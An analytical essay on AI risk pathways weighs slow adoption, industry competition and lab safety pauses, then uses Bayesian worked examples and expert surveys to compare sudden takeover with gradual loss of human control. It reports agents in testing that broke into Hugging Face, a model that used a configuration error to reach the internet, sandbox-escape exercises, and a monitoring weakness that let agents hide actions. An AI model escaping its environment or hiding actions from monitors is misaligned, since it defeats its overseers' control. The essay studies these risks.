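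No single row is conclusive. For example, spending on agents could rise for a while even in a strong loop if companies were willing to pay more to go faster. The second row comes closest to a direct test because it estimates the returns to research, but it is hard to carry out because it requires deciding how much human effort the work of a million AI agents is equivalent to.

Anthropic already has much of this information. METR saw Anthropic's data on algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on agents, but could not publish what the data implied. The randomised trial would need new work, and researchers who believe that AI makes them 12 times as productive may be reluctant to stop using it for even a few weeks.

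McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish "in the coming weeks" its own analysis of how fast it was progressing. The analysis would also cover where the company stood under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safety precautions to what its models can do.

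## Whether slow progress gives society time to adapt

AI can improve quickly in a laboratory long before it changes how a hospital or a tax office works. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe this delay as an important source of safety. By "normal" they mean that AI will resemble earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, with people and organisations still in control.

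### The case that adoption sets the pace

Researchers invent a method, such as the language model, and companies turn it into products. People then have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor think the later stages are much slower than the first, and that better models do little to speed them up. For example, air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though failing to modernise it has been very expensive.

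They also warn against confusing access with use. In a guide for their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but the survey counted uses such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

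Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption makes AI safer because AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when developers build it. A hospital can try a system on one ward, discover its mistakes and stop using it before anyone depends on it. Malpractice law, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices already discourage doctors from leaving decisions to a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor think outside limits like these can keep AI under control even if its goals don't match people's, and they don't expect this to be especially hard.

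Their best example is software engineering. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Yascha Mounk that AI now writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides the job roughly into thirds: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone will take responsibility for. If AI wrote the code instantly and nothing else changed, an engineer could finish at most 1.5 times as much work. Mounk replied that new companies might organise themselves around AI from the start and need much less human judgement.

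The claim that AI causes harm only once it is deployed is harder to defend after 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Slow adoption may protect jobs, but it does little to protect against a system that escapes during a test.

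Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their view is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that their framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. Having decades to adapt is also not much help if governments do nothing for the first one. Narayanan told Mounk that researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to respond to the harms of social media. He and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that governments could prepare for AI through ordinary policy, but governments have so far been reluctant to fund this.

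### The case that competition uses up the time

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to have less time to adapt than slow adoption suggests, because those who refuse to delegate to AI will eventually lose out to competitors who do. Taxes and regulation may add to this pressure, since employers must pay social security contributions and meet safety standards for human workers but face few equivalent costs for AI. If these obligations added 25% to the cost of a worker's wage, an AI system that cost the same as the wage would be cheaper per unit of work even if it did only 85% as much.

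Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar problem in law and scientific research, where competition can turn productivity gains into an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer filings, neither gains an advantage, but a side that stopped would fall behind. They use this to explain why AI's benefits will be slow to arrive, but it also supports the argument about competition, because organisations adopt AI even when it leaves them no better off.

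AI will keep improving while people adapt to earlier versions. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates how long several changes would take, counting from the first AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

| Change | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | No estimate |
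| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

His ten-year estimate for adoption starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread to most jobs, and assumes that AI will spread faster, as it has so far. On his middle estimates, AI would surpass human geniuses six years before it did half of knowledge work. People would still be learning to supervise one kind of system when a much stronger kind arrived. These numbers are personal guesses, but they show that adoption can be slow and still not give society enough time to adapt. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes the related objection that effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual.

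Adoption can also look slow across a whole economy while feeling fast to the people affected. The economist Noah Smith argues on his blog Noahpinion that businesses usually adopt a technology once it becomes useful enough to pay for itself, and that each place then changes quickly. He cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines. Suppose AI transforms twenty industries, starting on a new one every year and taking two years to transform each. The whole process would take 21 years, but workers in any one industry would have only two years to adjust.

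### How far adoption has gone

At the end of 2025, American businesses' use of AI seemed to be stalling. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used a Census Bureau survey to estimate that 11% of Americans used AI at work, a percentage point lower than before. The fall was sharpest at companies with more than 250 employees. Adoption has since picked up. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. These figures are not comparable with the 11% estimate, which weights firms by their number of employees. At half a point a month, AI would take more than four and a half years to reach half of all firms.

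Surveys of workers find much higher use. About 55% of American workers say they use AI on the job, according to Census data in CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?*. The survey behind Mint's estimate asked about AI use in producing goods and services, and many workers may use it for small tasks that their managers would not count as part of that.

AI has had little effect on business so far. Between November 2025 and January 2026, researchers surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for a National Bureau of Economic Research paper. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports that 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% had seen no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% had seen none on employment. McKinsey's survey also found no rise in the share of companies reporting an effect on earnings.

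These figures are evidence against the prediction that AI would spread through the economy within a year or two. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, describes the adoption of generative AI as so normal that it is boring. But a normal start is about equally likely whether people will adapt successfully or slowly lose control, because either could begin with people using AI for small tasks and checking the results. Small early effects also don't guarantee that later ones will be small. CBS News cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showing that AI makes manufacturers less productive while they learn to use it and brings gains only later.

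### What people are handing over

How much people delegate to AI matters more than how many use it. Half of workers at small American businesses use AI, according to MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, but only 6% of those users say they automate whole processes with minimal human involvement. Most use it mainly for drafting, summarising and brainstorming.

Another survey suggests that small businesses are starting to trust AI with more important work. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 business owners who had taken part in the bank's support programme. Among those using AI, the share who used it for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. About 74% had no formal policy on how employees could use it. The lack of rules fits slow loss of control slightly better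 than adaptation, though many small businesses have few formal policies about anything.

McKinsey's figures on AI agents showed that large companies are delegating more too. Mowshowitz writes that purchases made by AI agents grew 80-fold in three months, though from a tiny base. If agents had been making one purchase in a million, they would now make only one in 12,500. That growth rate could not last long, but it shows how quickly people may delegate a task once the software works well enough.

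AI may already be affecting young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The cause is disputed. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. Both changes would have hurt young programmers even without AI.

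In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026), small and medium-sized businesses were about four times as likely to skip hiring someone because of AI as to lay someone off. This makes AI a more plausible part of the explanation. If larger firms behave similarly, most of the harm would fall on people looking for their first job. Managers might then report no effect on their existing staff while young people struggled to find work.

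Earlier technologies also eliminated entry-level jobs, and young people found other work, so the gap could be part of a normal adjustment. It would be more worrying if companies stopped training the people who would later check AI's work. Suppose it takes ten years to become a good auditor, and accounting firms halve their recruitment in 2026. In 2036 half as many new auditors would be ready to spot an AI's mistakes, and the shortage would be hard to see before then.

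### Whether competition weakens restraint

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

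In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025), which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had actually changed, to admit the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

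If competition erodes caution, one would expect companies to make their safety policies depend on what rivals do. A company might rewrite its policy for many reasons even if society were adapting well, but there would be less reason to expect the new version to include such a condition. In *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, Sharma and Monalisa point out that each company can then consider itself responsible even though the race as a whole is irresponsible.

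Yet both companies stopped some of their work later that year. After the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

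Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security standards caused "significant costs and delays" to OpenAI's research. More extensive monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause whatever triggered it.

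OpenAI's first round of repairs did not prevent a research model from using a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet in September. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October.

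Narayanan and Kapoor hope for this kind of learning from small failures, but outsiders could not confirm how well it worked. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

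OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. At the recent pace of Epoch's capabilities index, stopping all progress for that long would set a company back about one point, and the pauses stopped only part of OpenAI's work. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by November. A leading company can evidently withstand a delay of a few weeks, but nobody has shown that one could withstand a delay of a year.

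Weakened promises to pause are evidence for slow loss of control, while actual pauses are evidence for successful adaptation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance that a leading company would have weakened its promise by now was 80% under slow loss of control and 50% under successful adaptation. A weakened promise would then favour slow loss of control by 1.6 to one. If the chance of pauses like those of 2026 was 40% under slow loss of control and 60% under adaptation, the pauses would favour adaptation by 1.5 to one. Together, the two observations would almost cancel out.

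A longer slowdown would probably require companies to act together. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that AI development should continue but not outpace safety research. The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, usually fierce competitors, both supported greater caution. Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. Of these, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

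Smith doubts that slowing AI progress would achieve much. He estimates that halving the pace might delay an intelligence explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. This is a serious objection to slowing down if the danger is an explosion that nobody can control whenever it comes. The objection is weaker if the danger is a slow loss of control, because governments could use the extra two to five years to retrain workers and write laws.

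On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It could be a first step towards binding rules or could let companies appear cautious while they keep racing, so the signing itself does not favour either view of whether slow progress gives society time to adapt.

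### Observations that would separate the two

If people knew an AI had failed at a task but could not take the task back, that would be strong evidence of slow loss of control. Suppose a tax office discovers that its AI has been overcharging thousands of people, but cannot switch it off because the staff who knew how to assess taxes have left. If several institutions stayed in that position for years, it would be hard to say they were adapting.

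People can still reverse course. In August, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then restored more limited access. But dependence on AI is growing. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reports a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in which 78% of small businesses using AI said that limiting their access would slow their growth. Dependence does not have to mean losing control, since businesses would presumably say the same about electricity, and it has not taken control away from anyone. Organisations could learn more by switching off their AI for a day each year and measuring how much of their work they could still do. A fall from 90% to 30% over a few years would be a clear warning.

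People might also keep the authority to overrule AI but lose the ability to use it well. The Indian Express piece warns that someone who cannot understand a system's reasoning may remain legally responsible for it but have little real control over it. This would undermine Narayanan's argument that jobs will still need an accountable human. Companies could test for this loss of control by planting errors in AI's work. If reviewers caught 80 of every 100 errors one year but only 20 a few years later, their approval would have become a formality.

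Government budgets would provide slower but more decisive evidence. If workers' share of US output fell from about 60% to 30% while taxes on AI companies kept public revenue steady, the government would depend much less on workers. If it then cut schools and health care against the wishes of most voters, that would suggest slow loss of control, whereas spending the AI tax revenue as voters wished would be evidence of adaptation. This evidence is unlikely to come soon, because the executives in the four-country survey expected AI to reduce employment by only 0.7% over three years.

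Successful adaptation would also have to survive competition. The claim that competition makes restraint impossible would look much weaker if a company kept an expensive safeguard for a year while a less careful rival took its customers. It would also look much weaker if binding rules reduced a serious AI harm within a year or two of its discovery, instead of the decade or more that governments took with social media.

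## Whether evidence against one catastrophe makes another more likely

Smooth scaling curves are almost no direct evidence of slow loss of control, because competition could erode human influence whatever their shape. But step 3 of the original argument also has an indirect version, in which slow loss of control becomes more likely because sudden takeover becomes less likely.

Doctors often reason this way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013), antibiotics fail to cure an infection of unknown origin, which makes bacteria a less likely cause and several viral diagnoses more likely. The failure does not show which virus is responsible. If the doctor was never sure that the patient had an infection, the probability that there was none may also rise. Evidence against sudden takeover can likewise make several other outcomes more likely at once, including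 some that are not catastrophes.

### Two meanings of "confirm"

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished two kinds of confirmation that people often confuse. Evidence confirms a hypothesis incrementally if it raises the hypothesis's probability, and absolutely if it leaves that probability high, which usually means above one half.

A test for a rare disease shows the difference. Suppose one person in 1,000 has the disease, and the test is positive for 99% of people who have it and 5% of people who don't. Among 100,000 people, 99 of the 100 who have the disease will test positive, but so will 4,995 who don't. A positive result therefore raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to about 2%. This is strong incremental confirmation, but the patient is still almost certainly healthy.

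I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, argued that people should not say evidence confirmed a hypothesis if it lowered the hypothesis's probability, even if that probability is still close to 1. In the example, the positive test is evidence against the patient being healthy, although the patient is still far more likely to be healthy than not.

The Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2005) points out that one observation can incrementally confirm hypotheses that contradict each other, meaning that it raises the probability of each. It cannot absolutely confirm them, because two incompatible hypotheses cannot both be more likely than not. A smooth record could therefore make both slow loss of control and a good outcome more likely. It could also raise the probability of slow loss of control without making it more likely than not.

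### Bayes' rule for several hypotheses

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let H₁ to Hₙ be hypotheses of which exactly one is true, and let E be the evidence. For any one of them, Hᵢ:

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) ÷ P(E)

P(Hᵢ) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, also called its prior. P(E | Hᵢ) is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. P(E) is how probable the evidence was overall:

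P(E) = P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) + … + P(Hₙ) × P(E | Hₙ)

This sum is an average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by each hypothesis's prior probability. A hypothesis gains probability only if it predicted the evidence better than that average. Slow loss of control can therefore gain probability from a smooth record that it did not strongly predict, as long as the other hypotheses predicted it less well. It can also lose probability, even if it predicted the record better than sudden takeover did, when a good outcome predicted the record better still.

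### A worked example

The numbers below are invented to show how the rule works. In this example, the probability of a smooth record up to now is 30% if a sudden takeover is coming and 60% otherwise.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of a smooth record | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | 20% | 0.3 | 0.06 | 11.1% |
| Catastrophe in a fast continuous takeoff | 15% | 0.6 | 0.09 | 16.7% |
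| Slow loss of control | 15% | 0.6 | 0.09 | 16.7% |
| No catastrophe | 50% | 0.6 | 0.30 | 55.6% |

The products add up to 0.54, and dividing each by 0.54 gives the last column. The probability of sudden takeover falls by 8.9 percentage points, while the probability of slow loss of control rises by 1.7 points and that of no catastrophe rises by 5.6.

Slow loss of control now makes up 37.5% of the total probability of catastrophe, up from 30%, but that total has fallen from 50% to 44.4%. People who discuss only which catastrophe is most likely will notice the first change and may miss the second. The odds of slow loss against no catastrophe are still 3 to 10, because the smooth record was equally likely under both hypotheses.

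More evidence of the same kind could not change this by much. Even if people proved that a sudden takeover would never happen, and learned nothing else, the probability of slow loss of control would rise only to 18.75%, and the total probability of catastrophe would fall to 37.5%.

The gain is larger for someone who started out nearly certain of disaster. If a person gave sudden takeover 80%, the other two catastrophes 7.5% each, and no catastrophe 5%, the same smooth record would lower sudden takeover to 66.7% and raise slow loss to 12.5%, a gain of five points. This may partly explain why the argument appeals to people who already took an AI catastrophe for granted. They assign little probability to good outcomes, so less of the probability taken from sudden takeover shifts to those outcomes.

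### If a good outcome predicted smoothness better

The example treats no catastrophe as a single hypothesis, but that hypothesis covers both futures in which AI never takes off and futures in which people manage a takeoff well. Suppose the 50% for no catastrophe is split equally between the two, and that a smooth record is 90% likely if AI never takes off and 70% likely if people manage a takeoff well. A smooth record is then 80% likely given no catastrophe.

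The average probability of a smooth record then rises from 0.54 to 0.64, above the 0.6 expected under slow loss. The probability of slow loss therefore falls from 15% to 14.1%, and the total probability of catastrophe falls to 37.5%. Slow loss's share of all catastrophe still rises from 30% to 37.5%, as before. Slow loss becomes more likely only if the probability of a smooth record under no catastrophe is below 0.72. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within a tenth, so even whether slow loss becomes more or less likely is uncertain.

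How much the smooth record supports slow loss also depends on the measure of support. Philosophers have proposed several measures, and some arguments work with one but fail with another, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the original example, the probability of no catastrophe rises by more percentage points than the probability of slow loss. Dividing each new probability by the old one gives the same factor for both, 1.11. The likelihood ratio of each hypothesis against all the others together is 1.25 for no catastrophe and 1.13 for slow loss. On all three measures, the smooth record supports a good outcome at least as much as it supports slow loss.

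Bayes' rule also implies that if a smooth record raises the probability of slow loss, a visible jump would have lowered it. In the original example, a jump was 70% likely if a sudden takeover was coming and 40% likely otherwise. Seeing one would have cut the probability of slow loss to 13% and raised the total probability of catastrophe to 56.5%. If smooth progress made someone more worried about catastrophe overall, and a jump would have done so too, they should have been more worried from the start.

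### Adding the evidence that research is speeding up

Like the smooth record, METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace is evidence about takeoff, because it is more probable on some hypotheses than on others. Suppose the probability of this finding was 60% if a catastrophe in a fast continuous takeoff is coming and 30% otherwise.

| Hypothesis | At the start | After the smooth record | After the speedup too |
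|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | 20% | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Catastrophe in a fast continuous takeoff | 15% | 16.7% | 28.6% |
| Slow loss of control | 15% | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| No catastrophe | 50% | 55.6% | 47.6% |

Slow loss is now slightly less likely than at the start. Fast continuous takeoff has become the most likely route to catastrophe, and the total probability of catastrophe has risen to 52.4%. From the smooth record alone, a person would have concluded that the danger was shifting towards slow loss and that the total was falling, but the second observation overturned both conclusions.

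These results depend on how much one trusts METR's measurement. If doubts about it cut the ratio for fast continuous takeoff from 2 to 1.6, slow loss ends at 15.2% and total catastrophe at 49.5%, both close to their starting values. The results also depend on how likely a research speedup is under sudden takeover. Someone who expects AI to speed up research for a while before its capabilities jump might give the speedup a 60% chance under sudden takeover as well. The probability of sudden takeover would then recover to 17.4%, and that of slow loss would fall to 13%.

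The odds of slow loss of control versus no catastrophe stay at 3 to 10 in every version of this second update. Only evidence that is more likely under one of these outcomes than the other can change those odds, such as evidence about whether institutions can still take work back from AI.

### Pathways that overlap or follow one another

Bayes' rule requires mutually exclusive hypotheses, but the pathways to catastrophe can overlap. In the second half of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, people hand over work to AI gradually and then lose control abruptly. That story could reasonably count as slow loss of control, takeover, or both.

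Counting futures in which slow erosion ends in a fast takeover under both headings makes the total too high. If slow loss has a probability of 15%, fast takeover has 15%, and 5 points of each cover the same futures, the chance that at least one of them happens is 25%, not 30%. Treating the combination as a separate hypothesis avoids this double counting. One might give 10% to slow loss alone, 10% to fast takeover alone, 5% to slow erosion that ends in a fast takeover, 20% to sudden takeover and 55% to no catastrophe.

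Allowing slow loss and fast takeover to occur together can reverse the effect of the evidence. If the speedup in research has a 60% chance in the two cases that involve a fast takeover and a 30% chance in the others, the probability of slow loss, with or without a fast takeover, rises from 15% to 17.4%. When the two outcomes were mutually exclusive, the same evidence made slow loss less likely. So two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether faster research makes slow loss more likely, only because they define the two outcomes differently.

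One catastrophe can also prevent another by happening first. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a sudden takeover in the next ten years and, if none happens, a 20% chance of slow loss of control in the decades after. The overall chance of slow loss is 20% of the remaining 80%, or 16%. If new evidence cuts the chance of a sudden takeover to 11%, the overall chance of slow loss rises to 20% of 89%, or 17.8%.

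In this example, slow loss of control becomes more likely only because more futures last long enough to face it. It is no more dangerous than before to a society that reaches it. Similarly, a country that cures infectious diseases sees more deaths from cancer because more people live long enough to develop it, but that rise doesn't mean the cures failed. The total chance of catastrophe still falls, from 36% to about 29%.

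### Counting the same evidence twice

AI has improved steadily on many tests, but these results are separate evidence only to the extent that they are independent. Christiano's ten small observations could lower someone's confidence in a sudden takeoff from 99.9% to about 50% only because they were independent. If all ten reflect a single cause, such as steady growth in computing power, they may count for little more than one, and that person would still be 99.8% sure.

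We can multiply likelihood ratios only if, once we know which hypothesis is true, one observation gives no further information about the next. Test scores clearly fail this condition, because a model that improves steadily at one kind of mathematics will probably do so at another. In the worked example, a second smooth test would cut the probability of sudden takeover from 11.1% to 5.9% if it were independent of the first. Suppose instead that, after a smooth first test, the second has a 90% chance of being smooth under sudden takeover and a 95% chance otherwise. The probability of sudden takeover then falls only to 10.6%.

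Varied evidence supports a general claim better than similar evidence does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a biologist who suspects that all mammals carry a certain gene. Finding it in tigers and elephants supports the idea better than finding it in tigers and lions, because lions are so like tigers that they would probably share the gene anyway. Likewise, steady progress in programming and in running a warehouse would be more varied evidence than steady progress on two programming tests. Epoch's index avoids part of the problem by combining many tests into one score, but the evidence is still narrow if the tests are similar.

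People can also count evidence twice by updating a belief that already includes it. Anyone who now estimates the probability of sudden takeover has seen years of scaling curves, and the estimate probably reflects them. If the smooth record has already lowered that estimate to 11.1%, applying the record again wrongly lowers it to 5.9%. This is the same mistake as treating two similar tests as independent.

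Philosophers call a related difficulty the problem of old evidence. If someone is already certain of a fact, its probability is 1, and learning it again can't make any theory more or less probable. Yet Einstein's general theory of relativity gained support from an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. One answer is to ask what a person would have believed without knowing the fact. For AI, that means trying to work out what one would have thought in, say, 2018, before most of the scaling record existed. Few people wrote down their probabilities then, and those who didn't may now misremember having expected what happened.

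### Whether survivors can learn from surviving

Another worry is that a record without lethal jumps may be no evidence against them. If an AI had suddenly wiped out humanity in 2024, nobody would be alive to examine the record.

This worry comes from the study of natural disasters. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that people systematically underestimate the frequency of disasters that could have prevented anyone from existing to count them. Their main example is a supervolcano that has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, with humanity having a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Thomas (2024) quotes and disputes this example in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*.

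Out of 100 such periods, about 50 would have no eruption, 5 would have one that people survived, and 45 would have one that killed everyone. There would be survivors in only 55 of the periods, and they would know of an eruption in 5 of those, or one in eleven. The true rate, one in two, would be 5.5 times the rate they saw.

Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts this arithmetic but thinks it leaves out half of the evidence. If the eruption rate is one in two, people have a 55% chance of surviving any one period and about a six-in-a-million chance of surviving twenty. If the rate is one in eleven, their chance of surviving twenty is 18%. Surviving that long is therefore very strong evidence of a low rate. The quiet record suggests a higher rate than survivors have observed, but their survival suggests a lower one, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel. Survivors with a long record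 should conclude that the true rate is close to the one they see.

He compares the survivors to people in a diet study, where the strength of the evidence depends on how the researcher found them. If the researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none of them has died of a heart attack is no evidence about the diet. If the researcher had picked the ten at random in their youth and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence.

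To decide which case is more like ours, Thomas imagines a Martian who has watched Earth all along without ever being in danger. The Martian could have seen humanity die out, so on any view humanity's survival is informative to the Martian. But a well-informed human knows the same facts about Earth's history as the Martian. Their knowledge differs only in that each also knows which of the two they are, and Thomas argues that this has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt.

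The most disputable part of Thomas's argument concerns how many people ever exist. On some theories, finding out which person you are is evidence that there are few people, so any event that affects population size needs special treatment. He thinks ordinary reasoning about chance should not depend on such theories. The forum essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* also argues against correcting risk estimates for this effect, though its author was "extremely uncertain".

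The dispute changes the worked example only modestly. Sudden takeover has a 30% chance of producing a smooth record. Suppose the other 70% is split between a 45% chance of visible jumps that people survive and a 25% chance of jumps that kill everyone. If survivors should ignore the lethal cases, the chance of a smooth record becomes 30 out of 75, or 40%. The probability of sudden takeover then falls to 14.3% instead of 11.1%, and the probability of slow loss rises to 16.1% instead of 16.7%.

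The effect is even smaller for Yudkowsky's version of sudden takeover. He expects the lethal jump to come once AI is far better at improving itself, so he would have thought a jump before now unlikely. Thomas's argument allows people to treat their survival as evidence, but only about dangers they have already faced.

### How researchers divide the risk

The worked example needs a starting probability for each pathway, and surveys are one possible source. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke et al., 2021) went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. It asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to divide the probability among several scenarios.

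| Scenario | Average share |
|---|---|
| A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% |
| Many AI systems that seek influence fail catastrophically | 16% |
| AI pursues easily measured goals instead of what people want | 18% |
| War made worse by AI, or deliberate misuse | 26% |
| Something else | 25% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The third row, which describes the gradual drift in the first half of Christiano's essay, is the closest match to slow loss of control. On average, researchers gave it about the same share as a sudden takeover by one system.

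Respondents disagreed much more than the averages show. Every scenario received a share of 70% or more from at least one person, while 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less each. The typical respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (complete certainty).

The survey took place before most of the scaling record existed, so it cannot show how researchers responded to that record. But 69% of respondents had already lowered their probability of takeover by a single hostile AI since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues cautioned that these respondents might have decided that some other catastrophe would probably happen first, rather than come to doubt a fast takeoff.

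The question also asked for shares of catastrophe rather than the chance of catastrophe. Shares must add up to 100%, so researchers who lower one have to raise another, even if they think the world has become safer. In the worked example, slow loss rises from 30% to 37.5% of catastrophe while catastrophe becomes less likely. A survey that recorded only the shares would miss that decline in overall risk.

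Later research has been less specific. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) noted that the field still lacked data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, experts most often described a takeover by AI whose goals differed from people's, but some emphasised gradual disempowerment and the collapse of institutions.

In February 2026, the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* asked 59 people attending a summit for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the average was 34%. The survey did not ask them to divide that risk by pathway, but 43 of the 59 wanted the field to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing takeover by AI itself,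 although those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more.

Spending preferences are a poor substitute for probabilities, since people may want more money for a problem simply because few others are working on it. The sample was also narrow. One commenter thought the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety, and objected that widely read memos for the event had promoted AI-enabled seizures of power as a concern. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had largely decided which memos got attention, and that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading them.

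Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Some respondents may therefore include a mild form of slow loss in their 25%, while others may leave it out.

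People's starting probabilities differ far too much for any plausible reading of the scaling curves to bring them into agreement. According to another comment on the survey, estimates in an earlier forecasting tournament of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. In the worked example, the smooth record multiplies the probability of slow loss by only 1.11.

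### Hypotheses left out

Respondents to the 2020 survey put a quarter of the probability on scenarios that Clarke and colleagues had not listed. The respondents described some of these in comments, and most had never appeared in a public write-up. We cannot properly update the probability of these scenarios with Bayes' rule, because nobody can say how well an undescribed scenario predicted the evidence.

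Suppose we set aside 20% for unknown outcomes and scale down the worked example's other probabilities to fit, so that slow loss starts at 12%. Slow loss then rises to 14.6% if a smooth record had a 30% chance under the unknown outcomes, and falls to 11.8% if that chance was 90%. Either way, slow loss ends up 1.5 times as likely as sudden takeover, so comparisons between two known pathways are safer than claims about how likely either of them is.

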